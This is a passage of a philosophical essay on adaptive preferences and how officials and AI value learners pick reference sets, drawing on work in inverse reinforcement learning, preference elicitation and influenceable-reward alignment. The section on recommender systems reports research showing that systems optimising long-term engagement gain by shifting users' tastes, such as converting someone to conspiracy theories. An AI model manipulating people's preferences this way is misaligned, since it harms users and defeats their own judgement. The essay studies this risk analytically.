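Even if a tester were certain that someone's ranking had reversed, she would still have to decide which ranking to use. Health officials face this decision regularly. Many of them compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life multiplied by a rating of the person's health. A rating of 1 means full health, and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. One way to get a rating is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a particular condition. Someone who answers "six" gives the condition a rating of 0.6.

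People who have a condition often rate it higher than members of the public who only imagine having it. This difference can change which treatment an official should pay for. In a hypothetical case, the public rates a condition at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.8. One treatment would cure a patient for the ten years she has left. Another would leave the condition unchanged but extend a patient's life by five years.

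| Whose rating | Cure for ten years | Five more years with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Public (0.6) | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Patients (0.8) | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |

If the treatments cost the same, an official who uses the public's rating will pay for the cure, and one who uses the patients' rating will pay for the extra years. The patients' contentment makes curing them seem less urgent but keeping them alive seem more worthwhile. An official who dismissed that contentment as adaptation would therefore not always benefit them.

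In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, prefers to have patients describe their health and the general public rate the states described. Sweden's agency for medicine subsidies has preferred ratings from people who have the condition. Both agencies know that patients and the public rate health states differently, but measuring the difference more precisely could not have settled whose ratings to use.

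The public's mistakes may explain part of the difference. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs may think about the first terrible month and forget that she would learn to use a wheelchair, keep her friends and go back to work. Accurate information could correct this, and an official would have good reason to use the corrected rating. But patients may also have given up things they cared about, as the fox gave up the grapes. A keen climber who can no longer climb may come to care more about chess and rate his life as highly as before. He knows more than the public about living with his condition, but he also judges it by different standards than when he could climb.

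The English approach makes sense if public health care is a kind of insurance, since people choose insurance before they know what will happen to them. It makes less sense to a patient who learns that officials have valued her next five years according to the guesses of people who have never been ill. Researchers could find out when the ratings change and by how much if they interviewed people before they fell ill and again several years later, but officials would still need a reason to use the earlier rating or the later one.

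## What does an AI value learner add to the choice?

The designers of a value learner have to choose between an earlier rating and a later one before anyone uses the system, because the choice is part of the program. An official facing the same choice can wait until she has a case to decide. The designers also decide how the program describes options, which comparisons it shows people, how it predicts wants that nobody has expressed, and how much change in a person's preferences it treats as normal. Each decision fixes part of the reference set or the informational baseline, and the people who use the system may never see these decisions.

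### What behaviour leaves open

A program may not be able to avoid these decisions just by watching what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation. To do this, it must assume something about how well she pursues what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much the inferred reward function depends on that assumption.

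They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation, and it contains all her good sense, habits and mistakes. If the program observes the policy π, then any pair that satisfies

> p(R) = π

explains her behaviour. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because her planner might be one that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all.

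At least three explanations fit Jayamma's years at the kiln. She may like carrying bricks and do what she likes, she may hate it and always do what she hates most, or she may want nothing and go to work out of habit. We would normally reject the last two as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a program can't rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, explanations like these three are all about as simple as any that fit the person's behavior. For every sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way.

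The result assumes that the program already has a perfect description of the person's policy and surroundings, so further observation would not help. Since a policy covers every situation in the model, the program could correctly predict that Jayamma would take the moulding job if the owner offered it, without being able to infer from this whether she wanted it. The proof also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and may change their minds after hearing an argument.

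People infer preferences from behaviour all the time, and often agree, so the result does not show that this is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which they did not get from observation alone, and that a program needs some too. For example, if a program assumed that people who never ask for a better job do not want one, it would conclude from Jayamma's forty-five years at the kiln that she was content. If it assumed instead that people do not ask when they expect a refusal, it would leave the question open.

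### An option that the features leave out

Designers often assume that people choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, used this assumption in a system that learns how someone wants a robot to behave. It shows her two routes and asks which she prefers. It scores each route ξ by

> R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ).

For a delivery robot, the features Φ(ξ) are the length of the route and how much of it crosses grass, asphalt and other surfaces. The weights w represent how much she cares about each feature. The system does not know her weights, so it keeps a probability for each possible set and updates these after every answer. It assumes that she picks route A over route B with probability

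> e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

It chooses what to ask in four steps.

1. It samples many possible sets of weights and keeps a few that differ widely.
2. For each set, it computes a route that would suit someone who had those weights.
3. It calculates how much her answer about each pair of routes would be expected to reduce its uncertainty, and selects the most informative pair.
4. It repeats this in altered surroundings, for example with gravel in place of grass, and shows her the best pair it has found.

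Tung and colleagues tested the system with 25 people, who each answered six such questions per task. The experimenters knew the correct rewards because they had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the robot off asphalt. The median correlation between the learned and correct rewards was 0.97 when the robot had to carry coffee across a cluttered table and 0.78 when it made deliveries. The better of two rival methods reached 0.75 on the table task and 0.57 on deliveries, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. The study shows that CRED can recover an assigned preference from a few answers. The experimenters did not test whether anyone's own preferences had adapted.

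The "counterfactual reasoning" in CRED's name means finding the route that would be best if a certain set of weights were the true one. CRED's search through altered surroundings comes closer to the counterfactual test, but it can alter only what the designers have made adjustable.

We can see the effect of a missing feature by applying the same method to the woman who works unpaid at home. Suppose the designers describe jobs only by pay and hours. The plain town job and the town job with childcare and transport then have identical features. Every set of weights gives them the same score, so the system predicts that she would pick either with a probability of one half. Her answer could not change the probability of any set of weights, so the question has an expected information value of zero. The system would never select it while any other question had a positive expected information value.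 If she turned down the plain job, the system might infer that she dislikes long hours, and would then predict that she would turn down the job with childcare too.

This follows from the formulas, and it matters little for a robot that only has to avoid a lawn. In the woman's case, the designers could add childcare to the features, but they would also have to think of the walk home and the foreman. They could let her type in any missing features, though she might not mention childcare if no employer in the district had ever offered it.

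A model with fixed weights also can't represent a ranking that reverses. Suppose the designers do include childcare, and the woman prefers home to that job five times while the job is out of reach, then prefers the job five times once she can have it. Under the ranking version of the test, her original preference would count as adaptive. But if the model uses one set of weights for all ten answers, the best fit is that she is indifferent and answers at random.

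### Predicting wants that nobody has shown

People never get a chance to show most of what they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. A music service can use what similar listeners enjoy to predict whether he will like an unfamiliar band. He doubts this approach works for highly personal situations or for events that have never happened.

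He suggests inferring a person's values from her other values. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, a program can infer that she values the vaccine. In his notation, the value of an outcome o is

> V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. The impact is how much o changes her prospects for x, measured as the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it does not.

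We can use this to predict what the woman at home would think of the town job. Say she dislikes the work itself, so r is −3, and she values paying her daughter's school fees at 10 and failing to pay them at 0. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of paying them if she takes the job and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. The impact is 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5, so the job has a value of 2 and the program predicts she would welcome it. But if she wrongly believes that the firm keeps back most of the wages, she might put her chance with the job at only 50 per cent. The impact then falls to 1 and the value of the job to −2.

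De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these results an AI system should act on, so his method still needs an informational baseline. In his example, someone smokes because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The system could help the smoker get either what he wants or what he would want if he had accurate beliefs.

The word "otherwise" in the woman's case also stands for an unstated alternative to the town job. If that alternative were field labour rather than staying at home, she might have a 70 per cent chance of paying the fees without the job. The impact would then be 2 and the value of the job −1. The formula uses whatever she expects to do instead of the job, which suits a program predicting her reaction. But a tester who suspects that her expectations have adapted would want to vary them.

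The method should work fairly well for people whose basic aims have not adapted to their circumstances. Jayamma wanted to support her children, so a program could infer that better pay would matter to her even if she never mentioned it. It would have much less evidence to use with someone who had adapted completely. De Font-Reaulx argues for the method but did not test it on a working system.

Designers could instead ask a language model, a system that learns to predict text, to answer as the woman would. This brings back the problem of choosing people to compare her with. Suppose that 80 per cent of women in town would take the job, but only 30 per cent of women in her village. If nine tenths of the relevant text came from women in town and the rest from women in her village, a model that reproduced the average would predict that 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 per cent of women like her would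 take it. Developers also train language models to give answers that the developers approve of. A model trained to give favourable answers about paid work for women might overstate how much she wants the job.

A designer might look for such a skew by comparing the simulated answers with a survey of the woman's village. This would show how accurately the model describes the village, but it would be a poor test of whether the model can help detect adaptive preferences. If women there have adapted to having no jobs, a model that matches their answers perfectly has reproduced the adaptation. The designer would need answers from similar women who had been offered a job.

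### Which questions may the learner ask?

Stuart Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* takes a more cautious approach to imagined questions. He observes that people think about few of their preferences at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing has views on music and politics, but they only come to mind when something prompts them. He defines a hypothetical as a short event that would prompt them, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television in the background. The person need not answer aloud, as long as the event makes her judge one state of affairs better than another.

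Armstrong imagines listing all the short events that could happen to a person within, say, a week, treating each as the first such event of that week. An event is a one-step hypothetical if it makes her consider something new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Ideally, a table would show which judgement each event on the list would prompt. Nobody could run all these trials on one person, so an AI system would have to estimate the results.

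Armstrong requires the events to be short, and each to come first, to keep the system from changing the person's values while trying to discover them. He contrasts this with asking what she would think if she were smarter. His restriction avoids some of the problems with full information, since nobody has to imagine a woman who remembers thousands of lives.

It still leaves many events to choose from. A friend could ask the woman at home, "Would you like your own wages?" or "Would you leave your children with a stranger?" Both questions take a few seconds, and either could be the first of the week. Armstrong expects different wordings to produce contradictory answers, more often for new questions than for familiar ones. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He thinks the pattern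 of contradictions is informative.

But someone has to decide how much each question counts. A simple majority may favour the job if a designer writes six questions that mention wages and four that mention strangers, and may favour staying at home if the numbers are reversed. A rule for which questions to include and how to weigh them would at least prevent the system from picking questions that produce a convenient answer.

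Keeping the events short also affects the verdict. A question from a friend may bring back a wish that the woman has put out of her mind, but it is unlikely to undo the effect of twenty years without a job. Her first reaction will often be the adapted one. Armstrong's limit protects her from manipulation by the system but leaves earlier influences on her in place.

### How much change counts as normal?

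Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video sites and social media, raise the problem in another form because they can influence people for years. A system that aims for long-term engagement may do better by changing users' tastes than by satisfying the ones they have. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing such changes with "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes that would occur in someone who could access all the content and take it all in. No such person exists, so they used a user whose recommender picks content at random as an approximation.

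They tested this on simulated users, in an environment built so that a long-term system could gain by shifting tastes. The table gives the total engagement with what each system showed, calculated separately from the tastes users actually developed, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with the random recommender.

| System | Tastes users developed | Starting tastes | Tastes with random recommender |
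|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalties for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term system scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. Training with penalties largely corrected this but somewhat reduced engagement. The training rewarded the penalised system for all three measures, so its good scores show that the training worked, not that random content is the right standard.

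Random content is a problem when testing for adaptive preferences because it comes from the same world as the limited options. If 95 of 100 programmes about married women show them at home, a random recommender will mostly show wives at home. If a woman then grows more attached to staying at home, her shift counts as "natural", while a system that showed working wives half the time might be penalised. Carroll and colleagues never claimed that their safe shifts included every good shift, and they expected the method to penalise some harmless systems.

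In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight targets that a system could aim for when people's preferences change. They argue that we can say a system influenced someone only relative to a baseline. Their baseline is a policy of inaction, in which the system does nothing.

The earlier example of the woman at home shows how the targets differ. After hearing from the workers, she rated home at 6 and the plain town job at 5. After a year in the job, she rated home at 5 and the job at 8. Suppose a system can place her in the job or leave her at home in each of three years. A year in the job gives her the later ratings, and a year at home gives her the earlier ones. Without the system, she would stay at home for all three years.

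| Target | Ratings it uses | Best plan for the three years |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her ratings at the start of each year | Job: 5 + 8 + 8 = 21, against 18 for home |
| Final reward | Her ratings at the end | Job: 24, against 18 |
| Initial reward | Her ratings at the start | Home: 18, against 15 |
| Natural shifts | The ratings she would have had without the system | Home: 18, against 15 |
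| Constrained real-time reward | Her ratings each year, which the system must not alter | Home |
| Myopic reward | Her current ratings, for one year at a time | Home: 6, against 5 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever ratings the designer considers correct | Home or job |
| ParetoUD | Both sets; the plan must not be worse than inaction by either | Home |

Under five of the eight targets, she stays at home. For three of these, the result depends on what would happen without the system. If the firm had been about to recruit her in the second year anyway, the natural-shifts target would use her later ratings in the third year and favour the job then. Using the totals also requires an 8 from the woman with a year's experience to be comparable with a 6 from the woman without it, which is doubtful.

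How far ahead the system plans can also change the answer. With the real-time target, home scores higher over one year, by 6 to 5, but the job scores higher over two, by 13 to 12. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of simple cases, influencing someone always becomes the best plan over a long enough period if her average reward is higher afterwards. Planning over a short period doesn't prevent influence either, since clickbait gains attention immediately and loses trust later.

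They concluded that each of the eight targets either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Some existing methods resemble these targets. Recommenders optimized for long-term engagement come close to using real-time reward. Language models are usually trained on people's ratings of their answers, which is more like using final reward because the raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

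We cannot tell from the numbers which influence to welcome. In one of the 2024 examples, Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. Under the real-time target, the system does better by converting him. Most people would object to this, yet many would be pleased for the woman who came to love her job. Carroll and colleagues showed that the influence could seem desirable if the same mathematical structure were given a different story, so a designer needs to know what the influence consists of.

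### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

Later work has extended the problem but has not settled on a target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses both papers by Carroll's groups and adds that societies change as well as individuals. A system that closely follows people's past preferences will fit them less well as customs change and new generations replace old ones. Designers therefore also have to choose what period their data on the woman's village should come from. Data from ten years ago might describe a place where no wife earned wages, even if several do now.

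*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and proposes limits on it. The framework separates a person's momentary wants from her goals, commitments and values, and also tracks her beliefs. One limit, bounded influence, compares her preferences under a system's policy with those she would have under a baseline policy. The differences over time must not add up to more than a budget B, and no single difference may be too large.

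In the three-year example, we can measure her preference for the job as her rating of the job minus her rating of home. This is −1 before she tries the job and +3 after a year in it, a difference of 4. If the baseline is staying at home, placing her in the job makes her preference differ from the baseline by 4 at the start of the second year and again at the start of the third. The total of 8 exceeds a budget of 5, so the system could not place her in the job. Now suppose the baseline is a district where firms recruit women as readily as men, and that she would have taken the job there in the first year. Placing her in the job then uses none of the budget, while keeping her at home would use 8 and exceed the limit.

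Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of difference open, and say that choosing them involves normative commitments. They suggest that the right baseline varies, so a teaching program might have to be compared with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when a person's existing path reflects structural harm such as discrimination. This exception covers many of the cases that concern Nussbaum and Khader, but applying it requires someone to identify the harm before choosing the baseline.

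Their other limits do not fill the gap. Reflective endorsement requires that a person not reject what happened when she looks back at the end. Three years in either place would meet this requirement, since the woman would come to prefer whichever place she was in. Epistemic integrity forbids a system to increase her factual errors. Kanwal and Tran do not count moral disagreement as factual error, so this limit would apply to a false belief that the firm refuses married women, but not to her view of what a good wife does. The system may correct the false belief but does not have to, so it would comply even if it never mentioned the job.

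Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors proposed in 2024 that designers align an AI system with norms for its social role, negotiated by the people concerned, instead of with preferences. For an employment adviser, one such norm might be to tell every client about all the vacancies she could fill, with their pay, hours and childcare. The system could follow this norm without finding out whether the woman's preference for home was adaptive. She would hear about the town job either way and could turn it down.

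That is an advantage over a system that has to diagnose her first. The norm would also be public and the same for every client, so she could complain if the adviser left out a job. But the people who negotiate the norm decide which vacancies count and how much the adviser has to say about them. If only employers and husbands took part, they might agree that the adviser should mention jobs outside the home only to women who ask. A woman who had given up on the idea would not ask, so the adviser could follow the norm without telling her about those jobs.

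## Can any choice keep out the values of whoever makes it?

The employment adviser could follow its norm without judging the woman at home only because other people had already decided which vacancies it had to mention. When a meeting, list or program supplies the alternatives, somebody else still seems to have chosen them. This suggests a general argument that nobody can choose the alternatives without relying on values, though some steps in that argument are much stronger than others.

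### The argument

1. To apply the counterfactual test, a tester has to choose a reference set.
2. The smallest and largest possible sets are useless.
3. Any set in between includes some missing options and omits others, so the tester needs a criterion of relevance.
4. Every criterion of relevance ranks some options as mattering more than others.
5. To rank options in this way is to make a value judgement.
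6. So the tester's values enter into every usable reference set.

Step 1 is true of anyone who uses the test. An official could give up testing and either take every preference at face value or offer everyone the same opportunities whatever they prefer. Defending either policy would also require appealing to values.

Step 2 is true of the choice version, since everyone passes with the smallest set of options and almost nobody passes with the largest. With the ranking version, a tester could include every conceivable option and look only for reversals, but would find far too many. Suppose the woman who works at home says she would hate to live on a houseboat, but would come to like it if she had one. The ranking version then counts her preference for home as adaptive. To exclude the houseboat as trivial, the tester still needs a criterion of relevance.

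A tester could try to avoid step 3 by drawing options at random, since a lottery doesn't rank them. But someone still has to decide which options to include, whether "town job" includes childcare, and whether carrying bricks and carrying sand get one ticket or two. And if the houseboat were drawn, the woman could reasonably question whether the verdict was relevant to her.

Step 4 is the weakest, because "mattering more" can mean that an alternative is more worth testing or that it would make for a better life. The retired villager's elder daughter tested his preference against a late bus because it was the smallest change that removed the obstacle. She ranked the bus above the flat as a thing to test, but she did not have to believe that a life with a late bus is better than a life in a flat, or that either is better than staying in. Perhaps she thought that people should not question her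 father's account of himself more than they need to. That is a value, so step 5 still holds, but it is not an opinion about how he should spend his evenings.

The argument therefore shows that some value enters the choice, but not which kind, or that it has to be the tester's own. She might take it from the person whose preferences she is testing, from similar people, from whatever every reasonable test agrees on, or from goods that nearly everyone recognises.

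### Letting the person's own values choose

Letting the woman at home decide which options are relevant to her seems to keep out the tester's values, but it lets in her own, which may also have adapted. If she thinks a good wife does not earn her own living, she may rule out every job, and her preference for staying home will pass the test.

Economists who try to measure freedom face the same circularity when they compare how much freedom two sets of options give a person. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) considers three ways to do this, using no preferences, a single preference or several. The simplest method without preferences is to count the options. Counting brings in few values, but it rates a choice between carrying bricks, stones and sand above a choice between carrying bricks and moulding them.

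Measures based on one preference ranking avoid this result but have trouble with adaptation. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. One common kind of measure pools the options from both situations, picks out the "essential" ones, and counts how many each situation offers. If only Bob's favourite is essential, the measure rates the situation before the ban as freer when he still wants to be a doctor. Once he prefers farming, it rates the two situations as equally free. It seems absurd that he could undo the loss of freedom by changing his mind.

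Many economists responded by replacing Bob's actual preferences with ones it would be reasonable for him to hold. Some defined "reasonable" substantively, for instance by what Bob might want in future, what his social group wants, or what a certain share of society wants. None of these definitions has won general agreement. Constanze Binder proposed a procedural definition, which starts from Bob's identities and deeper values. One option ranks above another only if it ranks no lower by any of his values. This gives a partial ranking, and his reasonable preferences are the complete rankings consistent with it. But an economist would then have to find out how Bob would rank the options by each of his values, which Bob may not know himself.

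Costella argues that the economists gave up on actual preferences too soon. Freedom is valuable partly because people express what they care about by turning options down. An option adds to this value if Bob can compare it with his favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and has at least one concern that favours it. The option of being beaten to death adds nothing to a choice that already includes a fulfilling life, because none of his concerns favours it. Medicine adds something even after he comes to prefer farming, if he still cares about healing people. The table shows how many essential options each situation offers.

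| What counts as essential | Bob's preferences | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only his favourite | Prefers medicine | 1 | 0 |
| Only his favourite | Prefers farming | 1 | 1 |
| His favourite and anything that some concern of his favours | Prefers medicine | 2 | 1 |
| His favourite and anything that some concern of his favours | Prefers farming | 2 | 1 |

A tester could borrow this rule to choose a reference set and include a missing option if it would serve at least one of the woman's own concerns better than staying at home does. The town job belongs in the set because she wants to pay her daughter's school fees. Unpaid work in a relative's house does not, because it would serve none of her concerns better. The tester need not claim that paid work is better, only that it would serve something the woman already cares about.

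This works only if adaptation leaves some of her particular concerns unchanged. Costella thinks it does, on the main philosophical accounts of adaptive preference, because people who adapt change how they weigh their concerns, not how the options rank on each concern. The fox may not fit this description. He now finds the grapes too green and fit only for louts, so both his taste and his pride count against them. His hunger still gives him a reason to want them, but a well-fed fox might have none.

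Costella recognises that her approach is limited when society has shaped the concerns themselves, which she calls higher-order adaptation. A woman in a conservative society, for example, may rank a miniskirt below a long dress by every standard she has. Costella treats this as a separate problem, which is reasonable for someone measuring Bob's freedom. A tester cannot set it aside as easily, because the women Nussbaum and Khader worry about most may have adapted in this way, and for them the test would still be circular.

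In *Measuring Opportunity*, Robert Sugden suggests ignoring the person's actual preferences and measuring how much opportunity she has to satisfy preferences in general, partly because people often lack stable or consistent ones. A woman's resignation to her situation would then not reduce her measured opportunities. But preferences in general presumably include a liking for houseboats. If all preferences count equally, the tester is close to including every alternative again. If some count for more, the tester needs a reason for favoring them.

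### Using what similar people have

A tester could include an option only if enough people similar to the person already have it. This keeps the alternatives realistic by excluding the large annuity and the houseboat, and a council can find out what the remaining options cost.

The result depends on who counts as "like the person". Suppose Jayamma's kiln employs 60 women, who all carry bricks, and 40 men, 20 of whom mould bricks. The tester includes any job that at least a tenth of similar workers do. If only the women count as similar, the tester leaves out moulding because none of them do it, and Jayamma's preference for carrying bricks may well pass. If all 100 workers count, the tester includes moulding because a fifth of them do it.

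A tester who compares Jayamma only with other women lets the employers' rule determine the reference set. Because that rule kept women out of the moulding job, the job now looks irrelevant to them. To compare her with the men, the tester has to judge that her sex is no reason to keep her out. That judgement is right, but it doesn't come from the employment figures. Comparing her with the men would also miss some inequalities, since few of the men at the kiln may have had much schooling either. The tester could compare her with the owner's daughters instead, but would again need to say why their advantages are relevant to her.

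### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

If every reference set is open to dispute, a cautious tester might use several and accept a verdict only when all of them give the same result. The woman's preference for home would pass if she would choose home from every set and fail if she would choose it from none. If she would choose it from only some of the sets, the tester would reach no verdict.

When the woman in the worked example does not know the long-run pay, she chooses home from {h, f, c}, but not when the set also includes the job with childcare and transport (k). A tester who uses both sets gets no verdict. If the tester drops the smaller set, her preference fails the test on every remaining set.

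Suppose the choice version of the test is used, a person's ranking of the options is fixed, and each set of alternatives contains the one before. Then only the smallest and largest sets matter. She passes with every set exactly when she passes with the largest, and fails with every set exactly when she fails with the smallest. Someone who wants to prevent unanimous failures therefore only has to get her actual options included as one of the sets, since everyone passes with those. Someone who wants to prevent unanimous passes can insist on a set that contains every option. If both succeed, hardly anyone will get the same result with every set, so the test will give hardly anyone a verdict.

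The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel worked out a more general theory of this kind, for people whose choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation by two things: the set of options X and an ancillary condition d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect what someone chooses but that the planner does not treat as relevant, such as the order of items on a menu. The analyst then selects the welfare-relevant situations, which are the ones from which to take guidance. Within that selection,

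> x P* y if she never chooses y in any situation where x is available.

They proved that P* never forms a loop and showed that it is the most informative criterion that never overrules a choice. Any other criterion with this property misses some of the verdicts P* gives and adds none.

Suppose an official asks the woman in two places about home, the plain town job and field labour, and she has a steady ranking in each place.

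| Where she answers | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, with her husband in the room | Home | Town job | Field labour |
| At her sister's house | Town job | Home | Field labour |

If both situations count, home and the town job each rank above field labour, but there is no verdict between the two, which is the only comparison the official wanted to know about. If he discards the answer she gave in front of her husband, the town job ranks higher. If he discards the answer she gave at her sister's house, home ranks higher. Counting more situations can remove verdicts but can't add any.

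Bernheim and Rangel do allow a situation to be discarded if the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they don't want to be run over. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience could identify such failures without any theory of the good life. But the woman understands the three options equally well in both places, so this reason excludes neither answer. An official who ignores her answer at home must think that her husband's presence distorts it, and one who ignores her answer at her sister's might think the same about the sister, who has worked in town for years and constantly recommends doing so.

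He also can't ask the woman which answer should count. Her reply would be one more choice, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that giving it a higher status requires "an arbitrary judgment". She might also reply differently in the two places. For people with severe dementia, whose own choices give too little guidance, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of people who are similar in other respects. This may be the best anyone can do, but, as with the kiln, someone has to decide who counts as similar.

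The remaining verdicts are still useful because they do not depend on any single disputed situation. For example, someone who objects to counting the sister's house must still accept that the woman prefers home to field labour.

### Is there a preference underneath?

A tester might reply that the woman has one real ranking of home and the town job, despite her two answers, and that we just don't know what it is. The right reference set would then be whichever one reveals that ranking. People with very different values could agree on which set that is, just as they can agree on which thermometer is accurate.

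Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that there may be no such ranking. They discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and could sell it back. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to see how this difference could be rational, but we can't tell from it which figure is mistaken.

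Many economists would try to find out what a student would say if she made no errors. Infante and colleagues challenge this idea by imagining Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. He could adopt a fixed ranking to be consistent, but it might be arbitrary, and we would learn little from it about what Joe wants.

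If the woman's case is similar, both of her answers may be free of error. A tester who relies on one of them would then be making the verdict rather than discovering it. This criticism is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel than to economists who look for true preferences, because Bernheim and Rangel's theory uses choices directly and can leave options unranked. Infante and colleagues still consider it close to the theories they reject, because it also discards choices so that the rest are consistent.

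Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that we can make sense of correcting preferences without supposing that a perfectly rational agent is hidden inside each person. He appeals to structural rationality, usually understood as how well a person's attitudes fit together. That may defend the general idea of correcting preferences, but it would give no reason to favor either of the woman's two rankings, because each is coherent on its own.

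The mug and cake examples also involve minor choices. Infante and colleagues allow that some corrections are uncontroversial, such as when a household buys the same electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff. Many severe deprivations seem closer to the tariff case than to the cake case. Vasanti did not want her husband to beat her, whether she was living with him or with her brothers. The sceptical argument is strongest where people see reasons for each option, as with staying at home and working in town.

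### Goods that many outlooks recognise

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve looks for common ground among people's values instead of within one person's choices. He wants a public standard of welfare that each person can recognise as covering what she wants for herself. The standard should also show "neutrality of judgement", meaning it does not endorse one conception of welfare as superior to the others.

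Voorhoeve argues that measuring how far people get what they want can't meet both requirements, because people care about which preferences they have, and these can change. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker, but only by losing his love of art. On a scale where 0 is the worst outcome by the person's own standards and 1 is the best, Paul now rates his life as an artist at 0.8 and life as a banker at 0.3. If he became a banker, he would rate that life at 1. If we use whatever standards Paul has at the time, the change raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores his wish to go on caring about art. If we use his present standards, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3, but this judges the later banker by values he has given up.

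Voorhoeve therefore suggests a list of goods and conditions that people with different values can recognise as generally important. It would include health, leisure, wealth, job satisfaction, the life one wants with family and friends, and whatever helps people keep or develop the aims they want to have. The usual objection is that a common list cannot fully respect each person's view of her own welfare. Voorhoeve answers that Paul's case shows preference satisfaction cannot do so either.

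The proposal resembles the overlapping consensus behind Nussbaum's list and raises a similar problem about whose conceptions count. Voorhoeve speaks of conflicts between "reasonable people". Suppose one religious group in the woman's village believes that wives should have no money of their own. If its conception counts, wealth may come off the list for wives, which would remove one reason to include the town job. If the tester excludes the group as unreasonable, she uses a standard the group rejects. Voorhoeve could reply that the group's members can see that money is generally important, even if they deny that wives should have any. This reply would keep wealth on the list but leave open whether wives are entitled to it.

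Voorhoeve also assumes that the changes in preference he discusses do not result from coercion, oppression or unduly limiting circumstances. He can fairly leave such cases out because his objection to preference satisfaction doesn't depend on them. Someone testing for adaptive preferences can't leave them out. She would have to know which circumstances are unduly limiting before deciding whose conceptions to consult, and that is much of what she wanted to learn from the list. Public reasoning could settle this temporarily, but someone must first decide who takes part.

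### Which values are objectionable?

All four ways of avoiding the argument require at least one judgement about what should count, so none refutes its weak form. But testers with very different values can choose the same reference set. For example, the table gives four reasons for including the moulding job in Jayamma's set.

| Kind of value | Reason for including the job | Someone who might disagree |
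|---|---|---|
| A view of the good life | Skilled work is part of living well | A woman who works only to feed her children |
| A view of justice | Employers owe women the same training as men | An owner who thinks he may train whomever he likes |
| Respect for autonomy | People should choose between real alternatives | A husband who thinks that he should choose for his wife |
| Tolerance for one kind of error | It is worse to overlook resignation than to question contentment | A contented woman who is tired of questions |

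A view of the good life is the most troubling of these when an official uses it to discount what someone says about her own life. If Jayamma tried moulding and went back to carrying bricks, an official who believed in skilled work might keep looking for something wrong with her preference. It would be worse if he told her that moulding was what she really wanted. Infante and colleagues compare two kinds of paternalism. A parent who limits a small child's chocolate openly overrules what the child wants. An adviser who describes an adult's choice as a mistake by her own standards seems only to be helping her, even if the standards are his. A perfectionist such as Khader at least states her idea of flourishing, so people can dispute it.

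A view of justice is easier to defend than a view of the good life. An official who includes the moulding job because women are entitled to the training is not claiming that Jayamma would be better off moulding bricks. He also cannot do his job without some view of what people are owed. But people disagree about justice as fiercely as they do about the good life, and the kiln owner may feel that the official has taken the women's side. The official has taken their side, and he must defend doing so by arguing that they are right.

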